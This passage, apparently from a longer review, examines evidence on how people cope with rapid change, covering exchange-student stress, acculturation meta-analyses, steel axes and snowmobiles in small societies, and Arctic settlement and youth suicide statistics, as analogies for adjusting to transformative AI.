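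Demes and Geeraert suspected that stress followed no standard course. They recruited 2,480 exchange students, with an average age of 17, from 46 countries who were about to spend eight to ten months with host families in 51 countries. The students reported their stress about three months and one month before departure, and about two weeks, two and a half months, five months and eight and a half months after arrival. Demes and Geeraert subtracted each student's stress before departure from the later scores. They then used a statistical method to sort the 2,015 students who had answered at least one survey abroad into five groups whose stress changed in similar ways over time.

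| Stress compared with before departure | Share of students | Went home early |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp rise on arrival, then a fall | 3.2% | 17.2% |
| Gradual rise to a peak around mid-stay, then a fall | 4.9% | 13.3% |
| Small, fairly stable rise | 40.6% | 3.7% |
| Small, stable drop | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Large, stable drop | 4.1% | 1.2% |

Only about 8% of the students had a marked rise in stress, and slightly more than half were less stressed abroad than they had been at home. No group had a honeymoon period in which stress dropped and then returned. Most of these students had little to recover from, so measuring their recovery time in months makes little sense. Among those who struggled, some were at their worst in the first weeks and others around four or five months in. A check-up soon after arrival would miss the second group.

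This is a fairly direct test of whether speed alone does harm. The students changed their home, school, food and often language in a day, but they had chosen to go and stood to lose little. If speed alone did serious damage, most of them should have suffered, and they did not. Comparing the exchange with life at home could make it look less stressful than it was, since exams or travel preparations may have raised stress before departure. But about 70% of a comparison group of friends who stayed behind showed no change over the same period, so the months before departure were not obviously unusual for teenagers.

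The worst-off students may also be missing from the results, because Demes and Geeraert had to leave out 465 who answered no surveys while abroad. The percentages in the table account for only about 81 of the 111 students who went home early. The other 30 or so must have been among the 465, so about 6.5% of the excluded students returned early, compared with 4% of those in the analysis. Both rates are low. The larger limitation is that the students were volunteers with a host family, a school place and a return ticket. Demes and Geeraert expect sharp peaks in stress to be more common among immigrants, because immigrants usually have more at stake.

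Students who relied on people in the host country for support reported less stress, while those who relied on people back home reported more. Calls home may make it harder to settle in, but unhappy students probably also call home more.

### Whether integration protects people

In 1997 Berry wrote that integration was the most successful strategy, and marginalisation the least, in virtually every study. In 2013 Nguyen and Benet-Martínez appeared to confirm the benefit of integration with a meta-analysis that combined 83 studies of 23,197 people. They reported a correlation of .50 between integration and good adaptation. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst (2021) reanalysed the same research in *Revisiting the Integration Hypothesis* and found a correlation of .09.

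The huge difference comes from the method. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst took a weighted average of the correlations. Nguyen and Benet-Martínez calculated how reliably the average differed from zero across the studies, and then converted that test result into a correlation. This produces a number that rises when the studies agree with one another, even if the relationship they agree on is weak. Suppose that 83 studies find an average correlation of .10, with a standard deviation of .17 between studies. The method then gives

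t = .10 / (.17 / √83) ≈ 5.4

r = √(t² / (t² + 82)) ≈ .51

If the standard deviation were only .05, the same average of .10 would produce a correlation of about .90. Someone who took the .50 as the strength of the relationship in a typical study would therefore badly overestimate it. At a correlation of .09, integration accounts for less than 1% of the variance in adaptation.

Even this small correlation doesn't show that integration helps, because people who are already well may find it easier to keep up two sets of friends and customs. A third factor, such as anxiety, could also explain it, since anxious people tend to take less part in either culture and to adapt worse. To get closer to cause and effect, Bierwiaczonek and Kunst combined 19 longitudinal studies of 6,791 people. They tested whether a person's acculturation strategy predicted later adaptation after controlling for earlier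 adaptation.

Longitudinal estimates are usually weaker because they remove differences that were there at the start. Suppose integration and wellbeing correlate at .10 when a study begins, and wellbeing at the start correlates at .60 with wellbeing a year later. Integration at the start will then correlate at about .06 with wellbeing a year later (.10 × .60), even if it has no effect at all. A longitudinal analysis subtracts that .06. For integration, what remained was close to zero, sometimes slightly positive and sometimes slightly negative. Bierwiaczonek and Kunst found the largest effect for separation, which predicted somewhat worse sociocultural adaptation later (−.13).

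The longitudinal estimates could be too low. If a strategy matters most in the first weeks, a study that begins a year after arrival will include its benefit in the baseline. About 69% of the people in these studies counted as integrated, which left few marginalised people for comparison, and many of the samples consisted of children or international students. Stogianni, Nguyen, Benet-Martínez and colleagues replied to the criticism in *The integration hypothesis*, arguing that the correlation of .09 is too low. But a strong protective effect would probably have left some trace in the longitudinal studies, so the old confidence in integration was not justified.

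How other people treat migrants seems to matter more. *A Meta-Analysis of Social and Contextual Correlates of Migrant Adaptation* (Bierwiaczonek, Vu and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,114 studies of 571,260 migrants, refugees, international students and expatriate workers. Sociocultural adaptation correlated at −.38 with perceived discrimination, .38 with migrants' feeling of connection to the people around them, and .32 with support from a supervisor at work or university. The broad pattern was similar in all four groups, although there was little research on some factors among refugees.

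Cultural distance, the difference between the old culture and the new one, correlated much more weakly with psychological (−.08) and sociocultural (−.16) adaptation. This is a problem for Toffler's theory, because distance is the closest measure in this research of how much change a person has to absorb. If the amount of change were the main cause of distress, moving from Norway to Japan should be much harder than moving from Norway to Denmark. On average the difference seems to be small, although results varied widely between studies.

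All of these are correlations, and some are probably too high. For example, questionnaires about migration stress and about wellbeing may both include questions about homesickness, which would make their scores correlate to some extent. Discrimination could make it harder to fit in, but people who fit in badly may also face more discrimination.

### Mixed findings on suicide

Among Asian-American, Hispanic and Black teenagers in the United States, those born in the country have a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those who migrated there. A simple theory of shock would predict the opposite, since the migrants went through the more abrupt change. *Acculturation and suicide-related risk in ethnoracially minoritized youth in the US* (Polanco-Roman, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 articles on whether acculturation could explain the pattern. Greater acculturation was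 associated with higher risk in 19 articles and lower risk in three, while the other five found no association.

The count makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. Several articles reused the same data, and about half used rough proxies for acculturation, such as whether a teenager was born in the country. Most did not follow people over time, and none examined deaths by suicide. The evidence was stronger for acculturative stress, which includes discrimination and conflict with parents, than for acculturation itself. In one study of 227 Asian-American teenagers, acculturative stress was associated with suicidal thoughts, but it no longer predicted them once the researchers accounted for general life stress.

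A close relationship with their mother may protect some teenagers from attempting suicide. In a study of 232 Hispanic girls, those who were more involved in Hispanic culture tended to be closer to their mothers, and girls with closer relationships had a lower risk of attempts. Involvement in Hispanic or American culture was not directly related to attempts. The families of teenagers born in the United States have often had longer to drift apart over language and values, which could be one reason these teenagers are at higher risk. Another possible reason is that healthier families are more likely to migrate. Neither explanation can simply be applied to suicide among Inuit and First Nations people, whose history includes forced settlement.

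### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A migrant joins an established society whose language and rules millions of people already know, so the newcomer can ask a neighbour, copy a colleague or marry into a local family. Transformative AI would change life for the neighbour and the colleague too. Some people would learn faster than others, but nobody would have grown up with the new arrangements. The benefit of local support that Demes and Geeraert observed may therefore be smaller.

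A migrant's new country also stays roughly the same while the migrant learns. Suppose that each month a newcomer closes a fifth of the gap between what they know and what daily life requires. In a stable society, 41% of the original gap is left after four months and 7% after a year. If the society keeps changing and adds new demands equal to 10% of the original gap every month, the gap shrinks but levels off at half its original size. If the new demands come to 20% a month, the gap never shrinks.

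These rates are invented, and people may get better at learning with practice. But the example shows why the Japanese students' recovery in four months is weak evidence of how long people would need to adjust to AI. If change continues, people may always be somewhat behind. That would resemble the chronic strains in Thoits' review, which correlated more strongly with mental health problems than single events did.

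AI may also be harder to get away from than a foreign culture. An unhappy exchange student can fly home, and an immigrant can spend the evening with people who share the old language. Someone who dislikes AI could avoid it at home, but avoiding it altogether would be harder if employers, banks and public offices all came to depend on it. In Berry's scheme, people in that position most resemble indigenous peoples and other minorities who did not move but had a new culture brought to them, and who could neither refuse it nor leave. The resemblance is limited because AI need not take away anyone's language, land or family life, and may leave most of their culture in place. People may also suffer less from losing status if everyone around them is a beginner.

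The four strategies don't transfer well to AI either. The evidence that integration protects even migrants is weak, so it is a poor basis for advising people to use AI while keeping their own skills and customs. That advice may be sensible for other reasons.

Other findings depend less on the details of migration. An abrupt change of surroundings need not harm most people when they choose it, have help and can turn back, and that result doesn't depend on moving to a foreign country. Reactions also differ so much that an average can hide a small group in serious trouble, so employers and schools that introduce AI have a reason to follow individuals. Competence and wellbeing are also likely to remain partly separate. A company could train all its staff to use a new system and conclude that they had adapted, while many of them were unhappy in their work.

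Support from supervisors could plausibly help too, since a manager can give people time to learn and protect them from unfair treatment without being an expert on AI. The migration studies can't show that this support would cause people to adapt better. An employer could test this cheaply by giving several teams the same AI system and having managers give extra support to only half of them.

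## New tools arriving in small societies

People can also face sudden change without moving, sometimes just from a new tool. Anthropologists have described several small societies in which an axe or a vehicle changed relations between old and young, men and women, or rich and poor. These cases matter for AI because a tool can upset a society even when everyone agrees that it works better than the old one. But the cases are hard to interpret because new tools often arrived along with new diseases, missionaries and the loss of land.

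### Steel axes on Cape York

The best-known case concerns the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people on the western side of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp spent 29 months with them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935, and published "Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians" in 1952. Taylor's *Of acts and axes* (1984) sets out Sharp's argument in detail.

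Men and women both needed stone axes for their daily work, but only men made and owned them. The stone came from quarries about 650 km to the south. Trading partners met at large ceremonies and passed it from one to the next in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs. Only older men had such partners, so they controlled the supply. A woman or young man who needed an axe had to borrow one from an older male relative, and each loan was a reminder of who had authority. A myth also explained the axe's origin and assigned it to one clan.

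The steel axes came mainly from a mission. The missionaries sold them, paid workers with them, and gave them away at festivals or to anyone they thought deserving. Women, young men and even children received them. Older men often missed out because they distrusted the missionaries, and some had to borrow axes from younger relatives or from women. Trading partnerships weakened, and men had less reason to attend the ceremonies. The missionaries became "bosses" of whole groups, a kind of authority that nobody in these societies had held before.

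Nobody had difficulty using a steel axe, but the older men lost authority because of how the missionaries distributed the axes. These men might have kept more of their authority if everyone else had received axes through them.

Sharp expected much worse to follow. Each clan had its own totems, which were animals, objects or events that myths linked to the clan and its land. Sharp thought these links were so tight that the system could absorb only a little novelty before it collapsed. The steel axe could have belonged to either the clan that owned the stone axe or the Ghost clan, to which people had already assigned Europeans and many of their goods. People had to place many other European things as well, and Sharp predicted that they would eventually abandon their beliefs. His prediction resembled Toffler's idea of a limit on adaptation, applied to a culture instead of a person.

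Taylor tested the prediction at Edward River, a mission settlement that many of the people Sharp had studied joined after 1938. He did fieldwork there between 1968 and 1975 and again in 1988. In *Goods and Gods*, he reports that the beliefs had survived. Adults and children could name their main totems, and the sacred sites could be matched with Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

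People had fitted new things into old myths. In one myth about a crowd fleeing a burning hut, those who got out unharmed now became white people, while those with worse burns became the ancestors of other peoples. When Taylor asked which place in the myths feral pigs came from, an informant replied that there must be one somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white man.

Taylor thought Sharp was wrong to assume that the clans' myths had to cover everything in the world. Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had lists as long, there would have been about 5,000 totems, but Taylor never found another list nearly that long. People didn't need their own story for every object, as long as they believed that somebody had one.

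Rituals changed more than beliefs did. The last large initiation ceremony at the settlement took place in 1946. People had traditionally abandoned a hut when its occupant died, but they could not do this with the solid houses that the government built later, so they developed a "house opening", with dancing and a feast, after which another family could move in.

Taylor's follow-up is limited because most of the remaining Yir Yoront had settled elsewhere, so he tested Sharp's prediction largely on their neighbours. Beliefs survived, but by 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, violence and neglect of children. Taylor does not try to explain these problems. Axes seem an unlikely main cause, since missionaries and then state officials had managed the community for half a century.

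### What the Siane did with the time they saved

Among the Siane of the New Guinea Highlands, steel axes strengthened the men who were already important. European explorers first crossed Siane territory in 1933, but most Siane had no direct contact with Europeans until 1945. In the meantime, steel axes reached them mainly through ceremonial exchanges with neighbouring groups. In *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea*, Salisbury-Rowswell (1957) observed how a sample of men in one village spent their time over three months and estimated how men had spent their time when they used stone tools.

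| Men's activities | Stone tools (estimate) | Steel tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, building and other subsistence work | 81% | 50% |
| Ceremonies, courts and fighting | 6% | 18% |
| Individual visits to other groups | 3% | 6% |
| At home sick | 10% | 10% |
| Government work, mission services and football | 0% | 17% |

The estimates for stone tools are rough. They are based mainly on informants' recollection that clearing and fencing a garden used to take three or four times as long. The figure for ceremonies and fighting is the time left over.

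Before 1945, men seem to have used the time they saved for ceremonies and war. They did not use it to grow much more food. Whole villages began to attend weddings that had once drawn only close relatives and one or two important men. Three large wars broke out in one valley between 1938 and 1945, and the fighters burned villages and drove out clans. Salisbury-Rowswell found records of only four burnings in the previous 25 years. Men later used the saved time for government work, church and football.

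Women saved no time at all, because their work didn't involve axes. They still spent about 80% of their time on subsistence work.

The first axes and imported shells went to the "big men", who were prominent in ceremonial exchange. As these valuables became more common, the prices of brides and pigs rose. Young men had been able to repay help with a bride-price by raising pigs, but what they could produce was now worth little compared with the big men's wealth. The axes themselves spread more evenly. A big man needed only one for his own work, relatives could borrow the others, and soon nearly every man had one.

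Salisbury-Rowswell found few signs of the breakdown in norms seen elsewhere in the Highlands, which he associated with the gradual pace of change. Some neighbours who had early direct contact with Europeans stubbornly resisted road-building. In another area, where people had little experience of European goods, many joined a cult in 1947 whose prophet promised to turn stones into shells and sticks into rifles.

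This is some evidence that slower change does less harm. But the Siane also had more control. For 12 years they could fit the new goods into their own system of exchange without missionaries or officials deciding who received them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of pace from that of control.

### Snowmobiles and reindeer

Snowmobiles spread among Sámi reindeer herders in northern Finland much faster than most tools spread. *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) describes how four young, wealthy and influential herders in Utsjoki, Finland's northernmost parish, bought the first ones in late 1962. Within four years, herders there had given up the reindeer sled completely. The last man to travel by sled was 70, and he eventually bought a snowmobile too.

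Before snowmobiles, herders with sleds and skis spent weeks at a time with their animals and managed only one or two main roundups a season. With snowmobiles, eight to ten men could search about 2,000 square kilometres and sleep at home. In the winter of 1968–69 they held six main roundups, which gave them more opportunities to sell meat.

A snowmobile cost between $1,000 and $1,400 in 1969. Herders who couldn't afford one had to take on a severe financial burden to buy one or leave herding, because they couldn't keep up with snowmobile owners. Müller-Wille and Pelto saw signs of a growing gap between owners and non-owners in communities that previously had little class division.

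The Skolt Sámi, who live further south around Sevettijärvi, adapted the new methods to forests and steep hills by combining snowmobiles with skis and dogs. Pertti Pelto found in a 1973 study that the rising cost of machines forced many herders out. Itkonen reports in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (2018) that all the Skolts in Sevettijärvi used reindeer as a source of livelihood in 1951, but only 25% were involved in herding by 2002.

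Snowmobiles can't explain all of that decline. The Skolts had lost their home territory to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began to subsidise larger herds and gave nothing to people with fewer than 80 reindeer. Itkonen found that 85% of the Sevettijärvi herders objected to this policy.

Snowmobiles also made herders dependent on outside fuel and spare parts, which they had not needed for reindeer sleds. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, notes that oil prices and exchange rates now affect the household budgets of Arctic herders and hunters.

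The snowmobile had much less effect in the Russian tundra. Distances were long, fuel and parts were hard to get, and Soviet planners relied more on aircraft to move workers. Reindeer sleds remained convenient. Stammler describes his evidence as anecdotal, but it suggests that the snowmobile became hard to refuse only where people could keep it running and others were already using it.

People sometimes kept what they valued about their work even when their equipment changed rapidly. In an essay on the Canadian Arctic, Hoshang concludes that snowmobiles changed life a great deal, but the meanings and values people attached to hunting generally survived and in some cases became stronger.

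### Weapons and trade goods that people could not refuse

Refusing a weapon could be far more dangerous than leaving herding was for a Sámi herder. In the early nineteenth century, the Ngāpuhi people of New Zealand's far north traded with European ships and got many muskets before most of their rivals did. They then raided groups with few or no guns. Those groups needed their own muskets, so they put more labour into producing flax and food to trade for them. Ngāpuhi lost much of their advantage as guns spread.

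Estimates of deaths in this fighting, which historians call the Musket Wars, vary widely because nobody had taken a census beforehand. Historians also disagree about what caused the wars. Angela Ballara sees them as part of Māori custom and older quarrels, which had led to war before anyone had guns. James Belich emphasises potatoes, another European import, which fed war parties and freed men to fight far from home. Even if muskets did not start the quarrels, they made it much riskier for people without guns to face an enemy.

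Tools that weren't weapons could have a similar effect. *The Revolution of the Ax* describes how the Mojos of eastern Bolivia, who had been peaceful farmers, became slave-hunters for the Spanish to earn axes and knives. Neighbours sometimes attacked a group because it had metal tools. The Conibos of Peru wanted a monopoly on the tools and threatened to kill the local missionary if he kept giving them to others. A few groups in the Chaco, a lowland region further south, gave up their freedom rather than go without metal tools.

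In a sense, these groups chose the tools, but each group's choice depended on what its neighbours had. A group might have preferred that nobody in the region had the tools, but it could not bring that about by refusing them alone.

### Television in two places

Researchers were able to study the arrival of television without the effects of conquest or an epidemic. In the 1970s the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied a Canadian town they called "Notel", where poor reception had kept television out. They tested people shortly before television arrived and again two years later, and compared the results with those from two similar towns that already had it. Children in Notel became more aggressive in the playground and lost an earlier advantage on a test of creative thinking. Residents also took part in fewer community activities.

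The comparison towns make this better evidence than a simple before-and-after study. But only one town got television for the first time, so anything else that happened there in those two years could have affected the results.

In Fiji, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Anne Becker and her colleagues surveyed ethnic Fijian schoolgirls in 1995, soon after television reached their area, and surveyed another group three years later. Signs of disordered eating were much more common in the second group. Some of those girls said they made themselves vomit to control their weight, which no one in the first group had reported. In interviews, girls also said they wanted to look like people they had seen on television.

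The design was weaker than that of the Canadian study. Becker's team surveyed small samples, with different girls each time, and had no comparison area without television. Other influences could have changed over the same three years, and girls may have become more willing to admit to such behaviour. The interviews make it plausible that television had an effect, but the surveys can't show how large it was.

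Television took up people's time and showed them other ways to look and behave. Neither case fits the pattern of the stone axe, because television didn't replace a tool that one group controlled. Effects like television's may be harder to notice than a shift in authority, especially if nobody took measurements beforehand.

### Disease, conquest and lost land

In many first contacts, disease did far more damage than any tool could have. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, collected records of 117 epidemics that struck 59 indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Most were measles, influenza or malaria. The median epidemic killed 32 people in a population of 180 (18%) within a year, and the worst killed 97% of the population.

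Death rates were highest soon after a society's first sustained peaceful contact with outsiders. Walker and colleagues estimate that, x years after contact, the proportion of people who died in an epidemic was

0.26 × e^(−0.036x)

On this curve, the death rate is 26% at contact and halves about every 19 years. Individual epidemics varied widely, and the curve explains only 19% of the variance. Death rates also fell over calendar time, independently of the time since contact. Walker and colleagues attribute the declines largely to greater immunity and better medical care and conditions, though their data can't separate these causes.

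Kim Hill reached several groups within weeks of contact. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave food and antibiotics to a newly contacted band of 25 Ache in Paraguay, and only one person died as a result of contact. In Peru, missionaries cared well for the Yora for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within a few weeks after the missionaries went on leave. These are individual cases without a control group, but they suggest that sustained help can prevent most deaths even when contact is sudden. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* argues on similar grounds that contact need not be devastating.

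Observers can also mistake the effects of epidemics for the effects of new tools. Epidemics kill a disproportionate number of infants and old people. A society that loses many of its elders in one year may also lose ritual knowledge and trading contacts. An anthropologist who arrives ten years later and finds few ceremonies and steel axes in every camp could easily conclude that the axes caused the loss.

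The Siane case has this problem. A dysentery epidemic in 1944–45 killed up to a fifth of the adult men in some villages. Siane people often blamed such deaths on sorcery, and Salisbury-Rowswell could not tell how much of the fighting at that time was revenge for them. But warfare had begun to increase several years earlier, so the epidemic can't explain all of the increase.

The effects of new tools are somewhat easier to separate in Cape York, because a government reserve had left the groups Sharp studied on their own land. Sharp found that their population was shrinking but did not think introduced diseases were responsible. Even there, the axes came with missionaries, tobacco, European food and the memory or threat of violence from cattlemen. Separating the effects of tools is harder still where a state moved people off their land, as in parts of the Arctic.

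### Who gets the tool and who can refuse it

The outcomes differed partly because of who got the tool early, whose position depended on the old arrangements, and whether people could refuse it.

| Case | Who got it early | Who was at risk | Could they refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel axes on Cape York | Women and young people as well as men | Older men who controlled stone axes | Yes, but others would still have it |
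| Steel axes among the Siane | Important men | Young men with few valuables | Yes, but prices would still rise |
| Snowmobiles in northern Finland | Wealthy, influential herders | Herders with little money | Only by leaving herding or falling behind |
| Muskets in New Zealand | Groups with the most European trade | Groups with few or no guns | Only at great risk |

Tools that went first to people who already had wealth or influence tended to widen their lead. On Cape York, steel axes went to other people instead, which weakened the powerful. Refusing a new tool protected people only if they could carry on in the old way while others changed. An older man could go without a steel axe, for example, but he could not make his nephew keep coming to him to borrow an axe.

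These features fit the cases partly because they were derived from those cases. There are too few examples to prove that the features predict disruption, so they are better used as questions to ask about a new technology. Sharp did make a prediction in advance, but its central claim about beliefs was wrong.

Doctors, lawyers and senior programmers hold some of their authority because other people depend on them for knowledge. If everyone gets a capable AI adviser at about the same time, they could lose some of that authority, as the older men on Cape York did. If the best systems are expensive and go first to large firms, the snowmobile is a closer comparison, and small competitors may have to pay for AI or close. In either case, the right to refuse AI would offer a person little protection if colleagues, clients or rivals used it.

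Another reason for caution is that the best-known cases may not be typical, since scholars and teachers pass on striking stories more readily than dull ones. "Steel Axes" became a much-reprinted classic, although its most dramatic claim was a forecast. According to Stammler, "snowmobile revolution" became a standard phrase, while discussion of technological change in the Arctic relied only on studies from the western half of the region.

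Suppose 100 small societies adopt a new tool and 10 suffer serious disruption. If anthropologists write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, two-thirds of the published cases will describe disruption, even though it happened in only a tenth of the societies. The bias can also run the other way, because people harmed by a new tool may have died or moved away before anyone studied them. A fairer test would list every society in a region that received the tool before looking at outcomes, and then trace what happened to each one.

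## Forced settlement and suicide in Arctic and First Nations communities

Many Inuit began using tools such as the snowmobile around the time they moved into permanent settlements, which was a much larger change. In the early 1950s most Inuit in Canada lived in hunting camps of a few related families and moved with the seasons. By the early 1970s nearly all lived in settlements with a school, a nursing station and a government office. Alaska and Greenland went through similar changes at somewhat different times. In all three places, suicide among young people later became far more common.

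This is some of the most serious evidence that change can come too fast for a society. But governments also took away much of what people had and gave them little say, so speed is only one possible cause.

### From camps to settlements

Governments sometimes moved people directly. In 1953 Canadian officials shipped Inuit families from northern Quebec to two places in the High Arctic, about 2,000 km away. More often, officials made camp life hard to continue by putting schools, medical care, rented houses and welfare payments in the settlements. Parents who stayed on the land could be separated from their children for most of the year.

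Much of daily life changed at once. Teachers taught in English or Danish, and many children boarded far from home. *The Transition from the Historical Inuit Suicide Pattern*, by Hicks, Bjerregaard and Berman, quotes a presentation by a cultural institute in Igloolik, in what is now Nunavut, Canada, which described children who went to residential school between the ages of five and eight, suffered physical, emotional and sexual abuse there, and learned to be ashamed of who they were. Families crowded into small houses. Hunters lived further from their game and found few paid jobs to replace hunting. People who had led camps now depended on police officers, teachers and administrators who spoke another language.

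Denmark, which ruled Greenland as a colony until 1953, began an intensive development programme there in the 1950s. *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit* (Bjerregaard and Larsen, 2015) reports that the share of the population living in villages of fewer than 500 people fell from 68% in 1951 to 15% in 2010. Some changes were plainly good. Tuberculosis, for example, fell sharply across the Arctic once southern medicine arrived.

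### Suicide before and after the move

Some Inuit in the camps died by suicide. In *Statistical data on death by suicide by Nunavut Inuit, 1920 to 2014*, Hicks (2015) found 25 suicides by Canadian Inuit in police files from 1920 to 1945, a rate of roughly 20 per 100,000 people a year. Only one of those who died was a young person. Fifteen were adults in severe physical or mental distress that nobody could treat.

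An anthropologist reported a far higher rate, 575 per 100,000, for one group of about 120 people. Hicks rejects this figure because neither police records nor the papers of a missionary who had lived with the group since 1936 support it. High youth suicide therefore looks like a new problem rather than an old custom.

The table gives annual suicide rates per 100,000 people. The figures for Greenland after 1970 come from *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023).

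| Population | Early rate | At or near the peak | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Natives | Almost tripled in the late 1960s and early 1970s | About 40, with a peak in 1986 | 33 in 2000 |
| Inuit in Greenland | 14 in 1960–64 | 121 in 1985–89 | 81 in 2015–18 |
| Inuit in Nunavut | 10 in 1968–72 | 120 in 2000–04 | 109 in 2010–14 |

The Alaskan figures cover all Alaska Natives, not only Inuit. From 1999 to 2014 the suicide rate among Nunavut Inuit was 186 for men and 48 for women, and their overall rate was almost ten times Canada's. Men also have the higher rate in Greenland, but theirs has fallen since the late 1980s while women's has slowly risen.

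### The generation raised in town

Hicks's figures for Nunavut by age show who was most at risk.

| Age | 1989–93 | 1999–2003 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 219 | 458 | 274 |
| 25–34 | 151 | 138 | 198 |
| 35–44 | 53 | 55 | 85 |
| 45–54 | 19 | 27 | 74 |
| 55 and over | 18 | 13 | 28 |

People who were 55 or older in 1989–93 were already adults when most of the settlements grew. They had to replace more habits, and faster, than anyone born later. If the speed of the move had directly caused suicides, this group should have had a high rate, but its rate was not far above the Canadian average. The highest rates were among people who had never lived in camps as adults.

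That generation seems to have remained at higher risk in middle age. The suicide rate among people aged 45–54 was 19 in 1989–93, when that age group had been born between about 1935 and 1948. Twenty years later, when the group had been born between about 1955 and 1968, the rate was 74. The older groups are small, so individual rates are uncertain, but Greenland has a similar pattern. Youth suicide there began to rise among people born in the 1950s. Bjerregaard and Larsen found the highest peak at ages 20–24 among those born in the 1960s, and Seidler and colleagues found lower youth rates among those born in the 1990s than among those born in the previous three decades.

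Hicks and colleagues think government intervention left many parents with trauma, which led to heavy drinking and violence at home, and that their children grew up at greater risk of suicide as a result. Greenlandic research found that the emotional environment of a childhood home mattered more to later personality disorders than its social and economic conditions.

The best evidence about individuals comes from a study of all 120 Inuit who died by suicide in Nunavut from 2003 to 2006. The researchers compared each of them with a living person of the same age, sex and community. Hicks reports that those who died were more likely to have been abused in childhood, and to have recently had major depression or been dependent on alcohol or cannabis. *Protective Factors in the Inuit Population of Nunavut* reports that 60% of those who died had experienced depression at some point in their lives,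 compared with 25% of the comparison group. These are also known risk factors in other populations. However, relatives may search harder for painful memories after a suicide, which could exaggerate the differences.

The study compared people within the same communities, so it can't show why abuse and depression were common there in the first place. Evidence from Greenland helps a little. Seidler and colleagues report that people born between 1970 and 1989, when drinking was at its heaviest, had very high rates of childhood adversity, and that later generations had less. Frequent alcohol problems in the childhood home and sexual abuse were associated with up to four times higher odds of recent suicidal thoughts.

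### Did each rise follow state intervention?

If government intervention started this chain, suicide should have risen first where governments intervened first. Hicks and colleagues used the fall in tuberculosis to date the start of intensive intervention, because medical programmes arrived along with other government services. Tuberculosis fell first in Alaska, then in Greenland and last in Canada's eastern Arctic, and suicide rose in the same order some years later. CTV News, reporting on Hicks's research, says these rises began in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s respectively.

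The dates are approximate, since Greenland's suicide rate was already rising in the 1960s and Nunavut's in the 1970s. Three regions can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated trends would match one time in six. Alcohol, cash wages or television might also have spread in the same order. The lag of about a generation makes the argument more convincing, because it fits the high risk among people raised in town.

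Hicks and colleagues also noticed that the later a region went through this change, the higher its suicide rate became, and they suggest that "time compression" contributed. This is the strongest sign in the Arctic data that speed itself matters. However, they don't measure how fast each region changed, and the regions that changed later tended to be more remote and have fewer services.

Differences within regions are harder to explain by the speed of change. Nuuk, Greenland's capital, modernised early, and its suicide rate rose above 150 in the 1980s but then fell to about 60. East Greenland is poorer and much more isolated, and by 2015–18 its rate was three times the national rate. In Alaska the rate was 53 in rural areas and 14.5 in urban ones. Hicks and colleagues conclude that the areas with the most development in recent decades have generally had the lowest rates. People in Nuuk also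 had to cope with great change, but they had better access to work, education and health care.

### Community control in British Columbia

The best-known evidence that control protects people comes from Canada's First Nations, the Indigenous peoples who are neither Inuit nor Métis. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compared 196 bands in British Columbia. A band is a First Nations community that the Canadian government recognises, and many are very small.

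Chandler and Lalonde started from a theory about identity, which they and their colleagues had explored by asking teenagers how they remained the same person despite how much they had changed. Ordinary teenagers always found some reason, such as an unchanging character, but about 85% of actively suicidal teenagers could not. Chandler and Lalonde concluded that people protect their lives partly because they feel connected to their own future, and that young people find it harder to feel this connection when their culture has also lost its connection to its past and future. The interviews don't show whether losing this sense of connection comes before suicidal feelings, because being suicidal may itself make a future hard to imagine.

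The theory implies that suicide should be less common in communities that have held on to their culture or rebuilt it. Chandler and Lalonde had no direct measure of whether a community had done so, so they chose six markers from government data. They used coroners' records from 1987 to 1992 to calculate annual suicide rates per 100,000 people aged 15 to 24.

| Marker | What counted | Share of young people | Rate with it | Rate without it |
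|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | A large measure of legal independence | 12% | 18 | 121 |
| Land claims | Early efforts to secure title to traditional land | 64% | 87 | 147 |
| Education | Most pupils attended a school run by the band | 22% | 71 | 116 |
| Health | Some direct control, such as permanent local staff | 46% | 89 | 125 |
| Cultural facilities | At least one building for cultural use | 62% | 99 | 129 |
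| Police and fire | Substantial local control | 62% | 99 | 124 |

Communities with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides. The rate was 108 among all First Nations youth in the province and 24 among all its young people. In a statistical test, risk fell as the number of markers rose.

The markers reflect local control more than culture in the ordinary sense. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* notes that they may partly measure local autonomy. The suicide rates support this, since self-government made much more difference than having a cultural building.

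Chandler and Lalonde repeated the study with data from 1993 to 2000 in *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*. They included adults and added two markers: a majority of women on the band council and local control of child and family services. Each of the eight markers was associated with a lower suicide rate, and communities with all eight had no suicides.

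The Tyee's *Reclaim Indigenous Language* (2016) describes a 2007 study by Chandler, Lalonde and a colleague of about 150 First Nations communities in British Columbia. They found no youth suicides in communities where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language. The rate was six times higher where there was little or no connection to the language. Language predicted suicide better than poverty or unemployment did.

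### Small numbers and other causes

These results depend on few deaths. The 1998 study covered 97 youth suicides among about 17,900 young people. Chandler and Lalonde stressed that 111 of the 196 bands had none, but luck alone would produce about that many. The average band had 0.49 youth suicides over the period, so if every band were the same size and had the same risk, the chance of a band having none would be

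e^(−0.49) ≈ 0.61

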